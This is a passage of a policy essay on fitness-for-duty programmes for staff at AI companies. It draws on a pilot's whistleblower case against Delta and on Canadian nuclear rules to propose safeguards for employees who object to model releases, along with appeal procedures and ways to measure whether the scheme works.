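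A review board upheld the finding of retaliation in March 2022, according to a summary from the U.S. Department of Labor. Unlike the judge, it held that a medical referral isn't always retaliation. Judges should consider, for example, how long the process lasted, whether it was routine, and whether the employer treated similar people the same way.

The board also cancelled a $500,000 award for distress and loss of reputation because the evidence didn't support that amount. Flying's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports that a judge later approved a settlement for the same sum. The judge had originally also ordered Delta to post the decision at work and email it to certain employees (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). That remedy is useful because other pilots who had heard about the evaluation could learn that it was unlawful.

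### Protecting staff who object to a release

Suppose a release approver refuses to sign off on a model the night before its launch and sends the executives a long, angry message. Her manager says she is exhausted and hands the decision to a relief, who approves the release. The manager may be right about her condition, but he has also overturned her refusal. A manager could therefore abuse the first step of the response procedure to override someone who has just raised an objection.

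A manager might call someone unfit for duty to get past her objection to a release. The company can prevent this by keeping an objection open when the person who raised it goes off duty. Nobody should approve the release until someone outside the launch team has answered the objection in writing.

Petitt's case suggests several more safeguards:

- A referral must describe signs of impairment, such as confused answers. Disagreement, persistence and an angry tone don't count.
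- Nobody whom the employee has criticised may order the referral or act as the second observer.
- Whoever approves the referral must check whether a manager suggested it before the signs appeared, as Graham did.
- The doctor speaks to the employee before recommending an examination. Managers communicate with the doctor only in writing, and she gets a copy.
- She can get a second opinion. If the two doctors disagree, they choose a third within 30 days, without help from management.
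- She keeps her full pay throughout.

People who raise an objection are still subject to fitness-for-duty checks. If the approver smells of alcohol, a colleague should take over, whether or not the approver supports the release.

The law that protected Petitt, known as AIR 21, covers aviation, so most AI staff can't rely on it. American whistleblower laws often apply to only one industry. For example, the review board rejected a claim against three companies in the CVS pharmacy group because the food-safety whistleblower law didn't cover their business. An AI engineer needs to find out whether a law protects people in her job and the kind of report she wants to make. Her employer can offer similar protection in its own policy, which would require the company to reverse a referral if an objection played any part in it, unless the company could clearly show that it would have made the referral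 anyway.

### When to review the list

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission requires plants to assess their fitness programmes periodically, but it decides for itself which posts the programme covers. An AI company has to revise its own list, and an engineer's permissions can change in an afternoon. It should review a role when:

- somebody creates a powerful new permission or gives an existing one to more people;
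- tests show that a model can do more harm than the designation record assumed;
- a barrier fails, or a team removes or bypasses it;
- an incident or near miss involves a task that isn't on the register;
- the rota loses people, or a launch will keep the whole team working late.

The company should also review every role at least twice a year, in case a role has changed and nobody noticed. The permissions software can open a review automatically whenever somebody gains access to a dangerous system. Until the review is finished, limits on hours and the right to be relieved should apply, but alcohol and drug testing should not, because the company hasn't yet shown that the role justifies it.

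### Contesting a designation

The Canadian nuclear rules have no procedure for workers who think their post shouldn't be on the list. An AI company should have one, partly because its estimates are so uncertain. Anyone in a designated role should be able to read the designation record and challenge it. They might point out a barrier that the assessors missed, or show that the role involves 50 critical decisions a year instead of 200. Saying that they never drink would not be relevant, because the designation is about the role.

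The person who designated a role for checks shouldn't decide the appeal. A panel could decide it instead, and could include an engineer who knows the system, someone from another department and a representative chosen by the staff. The panel should give written reasons within about a month, and any change should apply to everyone in the role. During the appeal, the company can keep the limits on hours and relieve anyone who seems unfit for duty, but it should suspend random tests.

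The panel should also consider when a role was added to the list. If a manager added it a week after its only holder criticised a release, the company needs to show what changed about the work. Staff should also be able to ask for roles to be added, since an engineer may know that her director can restart an agent from his phone.

### Taking a role off the list

A role should come off the list when its permissions or barriers have changed enough to bring the risk below the threshold. A year without accidents or positive tests isn't enough to justify removing it, because the fitness measures may be the reason for that record.

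The on-call responder's role scored 5, above the threshold of 2. A second automatic check would bring the score below the threshold if it caught more than 60 percent of the errors that get past the traffic limit. If the check catches 16 of 20 simulated errors, or 80 percent, the role should stay on the list, because with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as low as 58 percent. If it catches 80 of 100, the true rate is probably above 70 percent, and the role can come off.

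Any alcohol or drug testing that depends on the designation should stop on the same day, including tests in a return-to-work agreement. The company should keep checking the new barrier, because the role will have to go back on the list if the barrier stops working.

### Measuring whether the scheme works

A low number of positive tests doesn't prove that the scheme works. The number of requests for relief is also hard to interpret, since an increase may mean that people are more tired or more willing to speak up.

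An anonymous survey can help separate these explanations. The company can ask people on the rota whether they worked a shift in the past year when they thought they were unfit, then compare the answers with the number who asked for relief. If 30 out of 100 people say they did but only four asked for relief, most cases are going unreported. If requests rise the next year while the survey figure falls, people are probably less afraid to ask for relief.

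The company should also compare how often it refers people who have raised safety objections with how often it refers everyone else. The numbers will usually be too small for statistics, so someone outside the company should read the file of every objector the company refers. Successful appeals are worth counting too, but if nobody appeals, that may be because staff think appealing is pointless.

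The best measure of safety is still how many planted errors the team catches, especially late in a shift and before a launch. The company can test the response procedure in a similar way, by having a night monitor who has agreed to take part give confused answers on a call at three in the morning. An observer can time how long it takes to get a replacement to the screen with the right permissions.
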